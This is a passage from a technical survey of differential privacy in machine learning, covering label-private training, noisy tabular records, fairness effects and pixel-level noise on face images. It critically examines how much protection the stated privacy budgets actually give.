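When no prior is available, Ghazi and colleagues build one during training. They split the data into parts and randomize the first part's labels with ordinary randomized response. A model trained on these noisy labels then predicts class probabilities for each input in the second part, and RRWithPrior uses those predictions as the prior when it randomizes the second part's labels. The final model trains on both parts. Since each label is randomized only once, the privacy budget per label stays at ε however many parts are used. The procedure is interactive, because people whose labels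 are in the second part must wait for the first model before randomizing them.

In a two-stage run on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2, the first stage used 65% of the images. For the rest, the algorithm kept an average of 1.86 candidate labels per image. The researchers also used mixup, which trains on random blends of two images and their labels, because networks otherwise tend to memorize wrong labels. The table gives test accuracy for CIFAR-10 and for CIFAR-100, which has the same number of training images but 100 classes.

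| ε | CIFAR-10, one stage | CIFAR-10, two stages | CIFAR-100, one stage | CIFAR-100, two stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 63.7% | – | – |
| 2 | 82.4% | 86.1% | – | – |
| 3 | 89.9% | 92.2% | 21.0% | 28.7% |
| 4 | 92.6% | 93.4% | 46.3% | 50.2% |
| 8 | 94.7% | 94.5% | 73.6% | 74.1% |
| No noise | 95.0% | – | 76.4% | – |

At ε = 4, the two-stage model loses less than two percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but 26 on CIFAR-100. Ghazi and colleagues did not count the tuning of their training settings toward the privacy budget. They also compare their results with DP-SGD, whose best published accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 3 was 69.3%. The DP-SGD model protected the images as well as the labels, so much of the two-stage model's 23-point lead reflects weaker protection rather than a better algorithm.

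Here too, the strength of the guarantee depends on the unit of privacy. On a set of about a million film ratings from 6,040 users, the two-stage method at ε = 3 had a typical error of 0.891 rating points, against 0.868 without noise. But that ε covers only one rating, and the average user gave about 166. By simple composition, the bound for all of that user's ratings is close to ε = 500.

### Later local methods

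*Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021) describes a local method, ALIBI, that keeps more information from each label. ALIBI writes the label as a list of K numbers, with a 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest, and adds Laplace noise of scale 2/ε to every entry. During training, Bayes' rule combines the noisy list with the model's current prediction to give a probability for each class. The training program can repeat this step as the model improves, and doing so uses no more of the privacy budget because it only post-processes the noisy labels.

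The method in *Enhancing Learning with Label Differential Privacy by Vector Approximation* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024) replaces each label with K random bits, one for each class. The bit for the true class is 1 with probability e^(ε/2)/(1 + e^(ε/2)), and every other bit is 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(ε/2)). Changing the true label affects the probabilities of only two bits, each by a factor of at most e^(ε/2), so the probability of any set of K bits changes by a factor of at most e^ε. The network learns to predict each bit separately, and its prediction is the class with the highest output. At ε = 2, the true class's bit is 1 with probability 73% and each other bit is 1 with probability 27%, however many classes there are.

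The advantage is largest on CIFAR-100 at small ε:

| ε | Two stages | ALIBI | Vector approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | – | – | 64.4% |
| 3 | 28.7% | 55.0% | 67.7% |
| 4 | 50.2% | 65.0% | 71.8% |
| 6 | 70.6% | 71.5% | 74.1% |
| 8 | 74.1% | 74.4% | 74.4% |

The figures for the older methods come from the original papers, whose training set-ups differed somewhat. Those differences can hardly explain a 39-point gap at ε = 3, so much of the loss in the two-stage results came from the choice of randomizer. On CIFAR-10, vector approximation reached 75.1% accuracy at ε = 1 and 91.6% at ε = 2, but at ε = 4 it was no better than two-stage training.

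Uneven class sizes cause a different problem. In *BlockRR*, Liu and Ding (2026) cut four of the ten CIFAR-10 classes to between 1,000 and 1,500 images and gave RRWithPrior a single prior for the whole dataset. By its formula, at ε = 2 the algorithm should keep only the six common classes. This raises the share of correct labels from 45% to about 51%, but the model never trains on a correctly labelled image from a rare class. Its accuracy averaged over the ten classes was 50%, compared with 76% for plain randomized response and 74% for Liu and Ding's own method, which still sometimes reports rare labels. The overall accuracy of their method, 78.9%, was indistinguishable from the 78.7% for plain randomized response. Multi-stage training is less exposed to this problem because it uses a separate prior for each image.

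### Central label privacy

A trusted collector can reach high accuracy with a much smaller ε. In PATE-FM, Malek and colleagues' central method, the collector divides the true labels among many "teacher" models, which can all learn from the unlabelled images too. A "student" model then trains on a few hundred or a few thousand labels chosen by the teachers' noisy votes. Each true label affects only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per image.

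On CIFAR-10, PATE-FM reached 93.7% accuracy at ε = 1.6 with δ = 10⁻⁵, while ALIBI needed ε = 8 to reach 94.0%. But PATE-FM's collector sees every true label, and the method took at least 1,000 times as much computing as ALIBI. PATE-FM also lost its advantage on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Its proven bound there was ε = 715 at 69.9% accuracy, compared with ε = 6.3 at 71.4% for ALIBI.

Attacks on the finished CIFAR-100 models gave the opposite ranking. Malek and colleagues gave 1,000 training images wrong labels and tested how often an attacker could recover those labels. The success rates implied an ε of 0.4 to 1.0 for PATE-FM and 2.8 to 3.5 for ALIBI. Like all audit results, these figures do not replace the proven bounds.

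### When one label is rare

CIFAR-10 is an easy test for label noise because its classes are equally common and a picture nearly always determines its label. Ad clicks are rare and hard to predict. In *Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2022) trained models on a million ad records from the advertising company Criteo, of which about 3% were clicks. They measured log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, so lower is better. Always predicting the average click rate gave a loss of 0.135, and the best model trained without noise gave 0.123. At ε = 2 or below, none of the label-private methods beat the constant prediction.

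This happens because randomized response flips 12% of the labels at ε = 2. Out of 100 ads, it turns nearly 12 of the 97 non-clicks into clicks and keeps between two and three of the three real clicks, so about four in five reported clicks are false. Correcting for the noise lowered the log loss at ε = 2 from 0.204 to 0.151, which was still worse than the constant. RRWithPrior with the overall click rate as its prior reported "no click" for everyone at ε = 2 and below. At ε = 4, where only 1.8% of labels flip, the corrected model reached 0.126.

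### Inferring labels from public inputs

The main objection to label privacy is that anyone who has the trained model and the public inputs may be able to infer the private labels by running the model on those inputs. Wu and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.1, using a prior from a model pretrained on other images. The resulting model classified 87.6% of the test images correctly, and the attack recovered 86.9% of the private training labels. They also prove that no positive ε can guarantee a limit below 100% on the share of labels an attacker guesses correctly.

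Their reply is that such guesses mostly use the general relation between inputs and labels, which an attacker could learn from other people's data. They therefore compare the attacker with the best possible predictor that knows this relation but has seen nothing computed from the training labels. Under pure label privacy, and if people's labels are independent given their inputs, the attacker's success rate can exceed that predictor's by at most

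1 − 2/(1 + e^ε).

The limit is 5 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 46 at ε = 1, 76 at ε = 2 and 96 at ε = 4. This answers the objection well for very small budgets but guarantees little at ε = 2 to 4, where local training on CIFAR-10 becomes accurate. The collector also holds the randomized labels, and with ten classes at ε = 4, 86% of them are true.

*Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar comparison to test another approach from advertising, which groups records at random and releases only the share of positive labels in each group. When both approaches gave the attacker the same measured gain, differentially private methods such as randomized response produced models at least as accurate as those trained on the group shares in most experiments.

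Attacks on finished models usually find much less leakage than ε allows. Kalemaj and colleagues audited CIFAR-10 models by testing whether an attacker could tell real training labels from plausible substitutes. For one-stage training, they measured an ε of 0.43 when the stated value was 1, and 2.02 when it was 10. But they measured only 2.13 for a model trained without noise, so the low value at ε = 10 reflects the limits of the attack more than the protection from the noise.

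Label noise also leaves the inputs unprotected. *DPMLBench* (2023), a comparison of private training methods, found that label-private models were more vulnerable to membership inference than models trained to protect whole records. If a clinic randomized only its patients' diagnoses, an attacker might still learn who had been a patient there.

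## Training on noisy loan and patient records

Lenders and hospitals usually need to protect the inputs as well as the label. A loan application lists the applicant's income and debts, and a patient's file lists age and existing illnesses. If all of these columns are private, each one needs noise, and a single privacy budget has to cover the whole record.

### Five places to add noise

*DP-UTIL* (Jarin and Eshete, 2021) compared five places to add noise: the training records, the loss function (the measure of error that training minimises), the gradients, the finished weights and the predictions. Only noise in the training records can, in principle, protect people's data from whoever collects it.

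Jarin and Eshete's loan data came from LendingClub, a US peer-to-peer lender. Each loan has 166 features, such as the borrower's zip code and length of employment, and the model predicts its grade, from A to G. The patient data has 18 features, including age, tobacco use and chronic conditions, and the model predicts whether the patient has COVID-19. The third dataset was CIFAR-10. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks at values of ε from 0.01 to 10,000. They measured the relative loss of accuracy, so a loss of 54% means a model kept 46% of the accuracy it had without noise. The table gives the losses for logistic regression at ε = 1.

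| Where the noise goes | Loan grades | COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Training records | 54% | about 0 |
| Loss function | 37% | 14.5% |
| Gradients | 36% | 12.9% |
| Finished weights | – | 20.1% |
| Predictions | about 0 | about 0 |

With noise in the loan records, the accuracy loss fell to 10% or less at ε = 10. The neural network's accuracy changed even more abruptly with ε. Without noise, the network predicted 71% of the grades correctly. At ε = 1 and below, it lost about three quarters of that accuracy and predicted about 18% correctly, compared with 14% for random guessing among seven grades. Above ε = 1, it lost almost no accuracy.

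The COVID-19 results look better than they are, because the logistic regression model was right only 66% of the time even without noise. Always giving the more common answer to a yes-or-no question is right at least 50% of the time, so the model had little accuracy to lose. Noisy weights reduced its accuracy by 20%, from 66% to 53%. The near-zero loss from noisy records shows only that the noise did not make a poor model worse. The CIFAR-10 baselines were also weak, at 37.5% for logistic regression and 39% for the neural network, compared with 95% in the label experiments by Ghazi and colleagues.

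Tuning may explain part of the accuracy loss on the loan data. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) reports DP-SGD results on a bank's marketing records, where the model without noise was 82% accurate. At ε = 1, changing only the clipping limit moved accuracy between 74% and 83%. A central method can therefore protect a table with almost no loss of accuracy if its settings suit the data. Turner and Honkela (2026), in *Efficient Provably Private Classification with a Tabular Foundation Model*, introduce PrivTab, a pretrained classifier for tables with a privacy mechanism built into its architecture. It aims to remove the need for this tuning, but whoever runs such a model still handles the raw table.

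Researchers disagree about whether noise reduces accuracy less when it is added later in the process. In *Privacy vs Utility analysis when applying Differential Privacy on Machine Learning Classifiers*, Selvarathnam, Ragel and colleagues (2023) found that it does, in tests on film ratings and shopping records. Jarin and Eshete found that adding noise to the finished weights usually reduced accuracy the most for logistic regression at small ε. Unlike Jarin and Eshete, Selvarathnam and colleagues tested their models on noisy records as well as training on them, which adds a second source of error.

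### What ε covered in these experiments

Setting ε = 1 does not give the same protection in all five places. For noisy predictions, Jarin and Eshete took votes among 30 or 40 teacher models, as in PATE-FM, and added Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to the vote counts. That noise covers only one prediction. By simple composition, a lender that used the system on 1,000 applicants could use a privacy budget of 1,000 on each training record, so the near-zero losses in the bottom row of the table are weak evidence about a system in regular use.

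A more serious problem is that the noise Jarin and Eshete used in their experiments gives the collector's copy of each training record much weaker protection than the noise in their general description of the technique. In that description, each of the d features gets Laplace noise at a budget of ε/d, which satisfies local differential privacy with a total of ε. For the experiments, they used two Gaussian methods, with the amount of noise set to protect the released model.

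For logistic regression, they followed *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation* (Fukuchi, Tran and Sakuma, 2017). The method applies to quadratic loss functions, which depend on the data only through sums over people, and it uses an approximation for logistic regression. If a curator could protect the model by adding noise with standard deviation σ to such a sum, the method has each of the n participants add independent noise with standard deviation σ/√n instead. The variances add up, so the sum contains the same total noise, and someone who sees only the finished model learns no more than if the curator had added it. The collector, however, sees individual records with noise of standard deviation only σ/√n.

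The noise on each record therefore shrinks as more people take part. Fukuchi and colleagues state that the local guarantee is of order √(nε), where ε is the budget for the released model. Jarin and Eshete trained on 25,000 loans, so at ε = 1 the square root is about 158. The full formula, with the constants that describe the loss function set to 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, gives a local ε of roughly 900. This understates the privacy loss, because the formula extends the classic Gaussian result far beyond ε = 1, where it no longer holds. At such low noise, the true ε is close to half the square of Δ₂/σ, where σ is now the noise on one record. It grows in proportion to n and is around 10,000 here, and none of these values gives a meaningful local guarantee.

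Fukuchi and colleagues scale each record so that its length as a vector is at most 1. In the example, the noise on each transformed feature has a standard deviation of about 0.012. Laplace noise at ε/166 per feature, for features between 0 and 1, has a standard deviation of 235, about 20,000 times as large.

That much noise would leave very little to learn from. At the rates given in the earlier section on averages, ignoring constants, splitting a budget of 1 across 166 features makes 25,000 records equivalent to about one clean record. The best randomizer would make them equivalent to about 150. For 5,000 patients with 18 features each, splitting the budget leaves the equivalent of about 15 clean records, and the best randomizer leaves about 280. The near-zero loss on the COVID-19 data at ε = 1 is therefore no evidence that a hospital could train an equally good model on locally private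 records collected at ε = 1.

Fukuchi and colleagues acknowledge that local protection weakens as n grows, and they propose adding more noise by multiplying ε by a small factor α. This changes the local guarantee to order √(αnε) and the bound on the model's extra error to order 1/(αn). But keeping the local guarantee near 1 requires α to be about 1/n at ε = 1, and the error bound then stops improving as more people join. In their test on up to two million US census records, the regression error approached that of a model trained without noise as n increased, partly because the noise on each record became weaker.

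For the neural networks, Jarin and Eshete followed *Input Perturbation* (Kang, Tong and colleagues, 2020), which adds even less noise. The noise's standard deviation falls as 1/n, where n is the number of records. With 25,000 records, 100 training steps and the unknown constants set to 1, it is about 0.0014 at ε = 1. Kang and colleagues say they give up some individual privacy for accuracy. They prove no local privacy guarantee, promising only "some kind of privacy on the original data", and they call the local privacy in Fukuchi's method "really weak".

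The noise looks too small even for the guarantee they do claim, which covers the released model. Averaging n independent draws shrinks the noise by a factor of √n, so each record needs noise of order 1/√n to protect even a simple average, as in Fukuchi's method. Noise of order 1/n would be enough only if every record received the same draw, but then anyone who knew one true record could subtract the noise from all the others.

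Jarin and Eshete also ran membership inference attacks and measured the attacker's advantage, which is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate. On the loan data, the advantage was larger with noisy records than with any other method, at about 10 percentage points for logistic regression at small ε and 4 points for the neural network at almost every ε. On CIFAR-10, the advantage against the neural network reached 38 points at the largest values of ε.

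*Classification Under Local Differential Privacy with Model Reversal and Model Averaging* (2026) tests classifiers on tabular data under local differential privacy. In one experiment, the method trained 30 weak classifiers on random samples of 60 noisy records each, evaluated them with the records of 1,800 other people, and combined them. The method was consistently more accurate than the alternatives, mainly at small ε. At larger ε, simple voting, simple averaging and training one classifier on all the data were about as accurate.

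### Unequal budgets across columns

Dividing the budget equally treats a yes-or-no column in the same way as a column with 74 possible ages, although randomized response destroys far more information in the second. Arcolezi, Makhlouf and Palamidessi (2023), in *(Local) Differential Privacy has NO Disparate Impact on Fairness*, instead divide it in proportion to the number of possible values. If column j has k_j possible values, its share is

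ε_j = ε · k_j / (k₁ + k₂ + … + k_d).

They tested the rule on Adult, a standard set of US census records, with gender, race, native country and age as the sensitive columns. The table gives the probability that randomized response keeps the true value when the total ε is 4.

| Column | Possible values | Equal budgets | Proportional budgets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 2 | 73% | 52% |
| Race | 5 | 40% | 23% |
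| Native country | 41 | 6% | 9% |
| Age | 74 | 4% | 13% |

The proportional rule more than triples the share of correct ages, but it makes the recorded gender barely more accurate than a random guess. Whether this trade-off improves a model depends on which columns are useful for its predictions. On Adult, the proportional rule kept accuracy steady down to smaller values of ε than equal budgets did. Equal budgets were better for predicting who had public health insurance in Texas, and the two rules performed about the same on law school records, where most of the sensitive columns had only two values.

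The overall loss on Adult was only about 1%, but Arcolezi and colleagues randomized only four of the ten input columns and left the income label unchanged. At their smallest budget, ε = 0.25, those four columns are almost pure noise, so the small loss suggests that the model could predict income nearly as well from the other six. A lender that considered every column sensitive could not expect the same result.

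Arcolezi and colleagues compared seven randomizers and generally got the best results from ordinary randomized response and a method that reports a small subset of possible values. Several of the others can produce records that list one person as both a man and a woman, which makes the data harder to learn from.

Another option is to treat all the sensitive columns as one column and randomize the combination. This avoids splitting the budget or randomizing related columns separately, but the number of possible values multiplies, reaching 30,340 for the four Adult columns. Makhlouf, Arcolezi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Multi-dimensional Local Differential Privacy on Fairness*, compared this approach with separate randomization and found that the two affected fairness differently only at large ε.

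The privacy budget can also be set separately for each column, based on its importance. *Utility-aware Privacy Perturbation for Training Data* (2024) scores columns by how private they are and how much they matter to the prediction, sorts them into a high and a low class, and sets the budgets accordingly. This requires a way to get the scores without exposing the raw records. Calculating them from those records would need its own privacy budget, and under local privacy the collector does not have the records.

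### Estimating the loss before choosing ε

An organisation that already holds raw records may want to know how much accuracy it would lose at a given ε. It could randomize the data and retrain the model for each value. Carey, Van and Wu (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Local Differential Privacy on Utility Loss*, avoid most of that work by using influence functions, which estimate how a small change in the training data would alter a fitted model.

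The procedure starts with one model trained on the raw data. The curator calculates the gradient g of its loss on the test set and the matrix H of second derivatives of its training loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves around the fitted weights. If randomization replaces some training records z with z′, the estimated change in test loss is

−(1/n) · gᵀ H⁻¹ · Σ [∇ℓ(z′) − ∇ℓ(z)],

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss on one record. The curator does not need to draw any noise, because the probability of each replacement follows from ε. Trying another ε only requires new weights in the sum, so the expensive parts of the calculation can be reused.

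Carey and colleagues tested 30 values of ε on ten group sizes. The estimates took about 6 seconds, compared with 950 seconds for retraining. On Adult, they randomized the labels of 1% to 30% of the people of one gender. The average error in the estimated change in loss rose from 0.0005 for the smallest group to 0.029 for the largest, because the formula assumes the change is small. When training corrected for the known rate of wrong labels, the error was at most 0.0015. On the Texas-style insurance task, randomizing the labels of 75% of the training set gave an average error of 0.047, while randomizing two input features gave 0.0009.

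The estimates help an organisation plan a release of data it already holds, which is the case Carey and colleagues consider. In their example, a company wants to publish a model it trained for internal use, and some customers ask it to randomize their data first. A collector that never receives the raw records would have to make the estimates on public data or volunteers' records, and the results might not apply to the people whose data it wants to collect.

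### Noise in the records that a finished model reads

Local noise can also protect people who use a model that someone else has trained. A patient might randomize their age and weight before sending them to an online stroke predictor. Zheng and Hu (2026), in *Quantifying Classifier Utility under Local Differential Privacy*, calculate how often the prediction stays the same. They find a region around the true record in which the classifier gives the same answer, then compute the probability that the noisy record falls within it.

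In the paper's simplest example, the classifier gives one answer for inputs between 0.2 and 0.8 and another outside that range, and the true input is 0.5. After Laplace noise, the input remains within the range with probability 1 − e^(−0.3ε). This probability is 45% at ε = 2 and reaches 80% at an ε of about 5.4.

They applied the method to a 79-year-old in a stroke dataset, adding noise to age and body mass index. The logistic regression model's prediction stayed the same at any body mass index as long as age, rescaled to between 0 and 1, was at least 0.63. The calculated probabilities closely matched simulations for this model and were somewhat too low for a random forest, whose decision regions have less regular shapes. The ε on their charts applies to each sensitive feature, so the total for this patient is twice as large.

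Zheng and Hu also tested four mechanisms on a second dataset, of bank customers, and relaxed the privacy guarantee to allow a failure probability of δ = 0.1. Under three of the mechanisms, the customer's device sends the true values one time in ten, which raises the measured accuracy but exposes some customers completely.

These results do not carry over directly to training. A model trained on thousands of noisy records can average out much of the noise, but a prediction depends on a single noisy record. A classifier trained on clean data may also be a poor choice for noisy inputs, because a model fitted to equally noisy data can predict better from them, as in the earlier regression example.

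### Whether some groups lose more than others

Average accuracy can hide a large loss for a small group. In central training, the evidence of this is mixed. Arcolezi and colleagues cite a 2019 study in which DP-SGD reduced accuracy more for disadvantaged groups, and a 2022 study that found similar disparities with private synthetic data. Both studies reused the settings of the model trained without noise. A 2023 study that searched for the best settings for each model found a negligible effect on fairness. Jarin and Eshete cite work on hospital data in which DP-SGD lost important information about minority classes in tasks such as predicting mortality.

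Local noise in the sensitive columns often narrows the gap between groups rather than widening it. When Arcolezi and colleagues trained a model on the Adult dataset without noise, it predicted a high income for women at 44% of the rate for men. With noise at ε = 0.25, the ratio rose to 48%. This is likely because randomization makes the gender column almost meaningless, so the model can no longer rely on it. The improvement was small, probably because other columns, such as marital status, still carry information about gender.

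Makhlouf and colleagues found the same tendency in tests on Adult and on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal risk scores. Randomizing several sensitive columns reduced disparities more than randomizing one. The noise mostly changed predictions for one of the two groups, and which group depended on how common the favourable outcome was. A lender could therefore change which group the noise affects most by moving its approval threshold, even with the same data and ε.

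A smaller gap in approval rates does not guarantee a smaller gap in accuracy. In the Texas insurance data, the difference in accuracy between people with and without disabilities grew from 17 to 30 percentage points after randomization, so the title of the paper by Arcolezi and colleagues is too strong in claiming "no disparate impact". *A Systematic and Formal Study of the Impact of Local Differential Privacy* (2024) responds to the conflicting experiments by deriving bounds on how far local noise can change a model's fairness. The noise can reduce or increase discrimination, depending on the privacy level and on how the attributes and outcomes are distributed together. A lender or hospital would therefore have to measure error rates for each group on its own data. This requires reliable group labels, which are often among the columns it has randomized.

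## Training on images with noise in every pixel

A colour image of 112 × 112 pixels, a common size in face recognition, contains 37,632 values between 0 and 255 (three for each pixel), far more than a loan application. Few methods guarantee a small ε for the whole image. Most define ε for a smaller unit, such as one pixel, a patch of pixels or one compressed feature, and their accuracy depends heavily on which unit they use.

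### Noise on raw pixels

Randomized response can treat a colour value as one of 256 categories. It then keeps the true value only 1.1% of the time at ε = 1 and 37% at ε = 5. At ε = 1 the image is close to random static, even though that budget covers only one of its 37,632 values.

Laplace noise can protect the whole image, but only at a very large scale. *Obfuscation of Images via Differential Privacy* (2021) gives the scale as (k − 1)nc/ε for an image with n pixels, c colour channels and k possible values per channel. For the face image above at ε = 1, the scale is about 9.6 million, while the values themselves run from 0 to 255. Averaging a million such images would still leave a typical error of more than 13,000 in each value.

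### Pixelization with noise

Fan (2018), in *Image Pixelization with Differential Privacy*, reduced the noise in two ways. The first was a narrower guarantee, which covers only pairs of images that differ in at most m pixels. The second was to divide a greyscale image into square cells of b × b pixels and publish only the average of each cell. Changing m pixels by up to 255 each can change the cell averages by at most 255m/b² in total, so Laplace noise of scale

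255m/(b²ε)

satisfies the definition. Fan's default settings are b = 16, m = 16 and ε = 0.5, which give a scale of about 32. Without the averaging it would be 8,160. Larger cells need less noise but lose more detail. At b = 16, a face photograph of 92 × 112 pixels becomes a grid of 42 grey squares.

A small m leaves most of a face outside the stated guarantee. Fan estimates that the area around the eyes takes up about 120 pixels in one of these photographs, and a pedestrian in a street scene about 360. The bound rises in proportion to the number of pixels that change, so with noise set for m = 16 and ε = 0.5, it is 3.75 for the eyes and 11.25 for the pedestrian. Two people's portraits can differ in all 10,304 pixels, which raises the bound to about 320.

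Fan tested the method on 400 photographs of 40 people. The attacker trained a neural network on eight noisy pictures of each person, labelled by identity, then tried to identify the people in the remaining 80 noisy pictures. The last column of the table gives the highest success rate any attacker could expect if the stated ε covered the whole image.

| ε for any 16 pixels | People identified | Limit if ε covered the image |
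|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.75% | 2.8% |
| 0.3 | 18.75% | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 43.75% | 4.1% |
| 1 | 77.5% | 6.5% |

Random guessing would identify 2.5%, and pixelization without noise let an attacker identify 96.25%. The noise did protect people, but from ε = 0.3 upwards the attack did far better than a whole-image guarantee would allow. *Privacy Enhancement for Cloud-Based Few-Shot Learning* (2022) adds a denoising step to Fan's method to make the images more useful. Denoising is post-processing, so it leaves the formal guarantee unchanged, but an attacker may also be able to improve the images this way before trying to identify people.

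### Splitting each pixel into 24 bits

Cao, Li and He (2026), in *LDP-Slicing*, a paper from the computer vision conference CVPR, blame the poor accuracy of earlier methods on how they represent pixels. Randomized response over 256 values treats 200 and 201 as being as different as 200 and 3. Written in binary, a value has eight bits worth 128, 64, 32 and so on down to 1, and an error in the last bit is barely visible. Their method has four steps:

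1. Convert the image to one brightness channel and two colour channels. Use a wavelet transform to separate the coarse shapes in each channel from the fine detail, set the coarse part to zero and put the image back together. People recognise pictures mainly by coarse shapes, while neural networks can also use fine detail.
2. Write each pixel's three values in binary, which gives 24 bits.
3. Divide the pixel's ε among the bits. Each bit has a weight equal to its place value, multiplied by four for brightness, and its share of ε is proportional to the square root of that weight.
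4. Apply randomized response to each bit, using its share of ε, and reassemble the pixel.

At the default ε = 20 per pixel, the top brightness bit gets a budget of 3.1 and stays correct 96% of the time, while the lowest gets 0.28 and stays correct 57% of the time. Splitting the budget equally would give every bit 0.83 and keep each one correct 70% of the time.

Splitting values into bits helps when the budget is small. With ε = 1 for a single greyscale value, this bit-flipping rule keeps the top bit correct 58% of the time, compared with 50.3% for randomized response over 256 values. At ε = 20 per pixel, the brightness channel has a budget of 10, and randomized response with that budget would report the exact brightness 99% of the time. The bit-flipping rule gets all eight bits right only 8% of the time, so it leaks less than its ε permits. But a guarantee that permits reporting the exact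 brightness 99% of the time is weak even for one pixel.

### Face recognition at different budgets

Cao and colleagues trained a face-recognition network on noisy photographs and tested it on standard collections of image pairs. The network has to decide whether two photographs show the same person, so random guessing is right half the time. LFW is the best-known collection. AgeDB-30 and CPLFW are harder because they pair photographs taken at different ages or from different angles.

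| ε per pixel | LFW | AgeDB-30 | CPLFW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.9% | 51.0% | 51.5% |
| 2.4 | 53.6% | 54.1% | 51.9% |
| 5.2 | 89.3% | 68.9% | 71.3% |
| 12 | 99.3% | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| 20 | 99.75% | 96.7% | 91.1% |
| 58 | 99.77% | 97.5% | 92.1% |
| No noise | 99.77% | 97.9% | 92.8% |

At ε = 1 and 2.4, the network does little better than random guessing, even though the budget covers only one pixel. At ε = 20, it loses almost no accuracy on LFW and less than two percentage points on the other two datasets. The network started from pretrained weights, so some of its accuracy may come from pretraining rather than from the noisy images.

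LFW is also an easy test. The supplement to *LDP-Slicing* reports results for the same network on two face collections it was not trained on. At ε = 20 its accuracy was 67% on VGGFace2 and 80% on CelebA, and at ε = 5.2 it was close to 50% on both. A separate network for chest X-rays did better at small budgets, with 76.6% accuracy at ε = 1 and 90.5% at ε = 5.2. However, each X-ray has 50,176 pixels, four times as many as a face image.

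Giving the important bits more of the budget improves accuracy without changing the total ε. At ε = 20, equal budgets reduced accuracy from 96.7% to 89.8% on AgeDB-30 and from 91.1% to 86.7% on CPLFW. Cao and colleagues call this loss catastrophic, but the loss on LFW was only 0.4 percentage points. Unequal budgets also add the least noise to the bits that matter most to the picture, which may help an attacker as well as the network.

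### From one pixel to a whole face

The stated ε of 20 covers one pixel. By composition, the bound on ε for a whole 112 × 112 image is 12,544 × 20, or about 250,000, which is too large to limit in practice what an observer could learn. Lowering the image's total to 20 would require a budget of 0.0016 per pixel, far below the value at which the network's accuracy fell to near chance.

Even for one pixel, 20 is too low a figure. The proof in the supplement begins with pixels that have already gone through the wavelet step, and Cao and colleagues write that this step uses no privacy budget because it is public and deterministic. That would be correct if ε covered the whole image. But removing the coarse part subtracts the average of each 2 × 2 block from all four of its pixels. If the original values are a, b, c and d, the first becomes

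a − (a + b + c + d)/4 = ¾a − ¼(b + c + d),

and the other three change in the same way. One original pixel therefore affects four pruned pixels, each of which the method randomizes with a budget of 20. Any one of the four noisy pixels satisfies the stated guarantee on its own, but an observer sees them all. By simple composition, the bound for one original pixel is 80.

Cao and colleagues accept that the worst-case guarantee for a whole image is loose, but argue that recognising a face depends on relations between pixels, such as contours and textures, which flipping bits independently destroys. They cite the low success rate of the attacks they ran as evidence.

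The argument has a serious weakness, because independent noise is easy to average out. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so their noisy values act as repeated measurements of nearly the same brightness. Suppose an observer has two candidate photographs and wants to know which one produced a noisy image. If their pruned versions differ in the top brightness bit at 1,000 of the 12,544 pixels, comparing those bits alone identifies the right photograph more than 99% of the time, even at ε = 1 per pixel. The recognition results also support this objection, since a network that matches noisy faces with 99.75% accuracy must be using structure that the noise has left intact.

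### Reconstruction and identity tests

Cao and colleagues tested whether attacks could recover a person's appearance or link a noisy image to a known person. To recover appearance, they first trained an attack using full knowledge of the method, with one network to undo the bit flips and another to predict the missing coarse shapes. They report that it failed to produce a recognisable face at medium and low privacy budgets. A second attack, trained only on pairs of original and noisy images, recovered nearly identifiable faces from a competing method but only distorted ones from LDP-Slicing, even at ε = 58. A third attack, based on a network that generates realistic faces, also failed.

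These results are encouraging for moderate budgets, but the noise probably does not explain the result at ε = 58. At that budget, the noise flips the top brightness bit in only about one pixel in 8,600, so most of the protection must come from the wavelet step or from limits of the attack. The paper's images support this explanation, since people can still recognise the faces at large ε without the wavelet step. Removing coarse shapes carries no formal privacy guarantee, and Cao and colleagues describe similar frequency-based methods as reversible.

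In the identity test, an attacker had to say whether a noisy image and an ordinary photograph showed the same person. On LFW, the attacker was right about 54.5% of the time, 4.5 percentage points above chance. Against the competing method, the attacker's accuracy was 12.6 points above chance.

The paper assumes that the attacker controls the server and fully knows the method. Such an attacker can do better by adding the same kind of noise to the ordinary photograph and using the recognition network to check whether the two noisy images match. The network does this task with 99.75% accuracy on LFW, so the low advantage in the identity test reflects a weak attack. At ε = 20, a server that has another photograph of a person can still identify them, although the method may hide what they look like.

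The supplement also derives a limit of ½·tanh(ε/2) on this advantage. The derivation compares the outputs for two values of a single pixel, so the limit does not apply to an attacker who sees the whole image. At ε = 20 the limit is almost exactly 0.5, which is the advantage of an attacker who is always right.

### Comparison with central training

Cao and colleagues also report that their method is more accurate than DP-SGD at every budget on CIFAR-100 and at every budget up to 12 on CIFAR-10. But DP-SGD's ε covers a whole training example, including its label, while their method's ε covers one pixel and leaves the label unprotected. A CIFAR image has 1,024 pixels, so ε = 12 per pixel gives a bound of 12,288 for the image. If a budget of 12 had to cover the whole image, each pixel would get 0.012, and even the top brightness bit would be correct only 50.05% of the time.

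Cao and colleagues also put DP-SGD at a disadvantage by setting δ to 10⁻¹⁰ to approximate a pure guarantee, which requires more noise than the 10⁻⁵ that researchers often use on CIFAR-10. But DP-SGD also had an advantage, because it relies on a trusted party and LDP-Slicing does not. Since the two methods protect different things from different people, the comparison cannot show which gives better accuracy for the same protection.

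Rao, Hawkins and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, decided against a similar comparison. Their central method protects images whose labels are public. It releases a trained model, while methods such as Fan's release a private image, so the team considered a direct comparison ill-defined.

### Noise on compressed features

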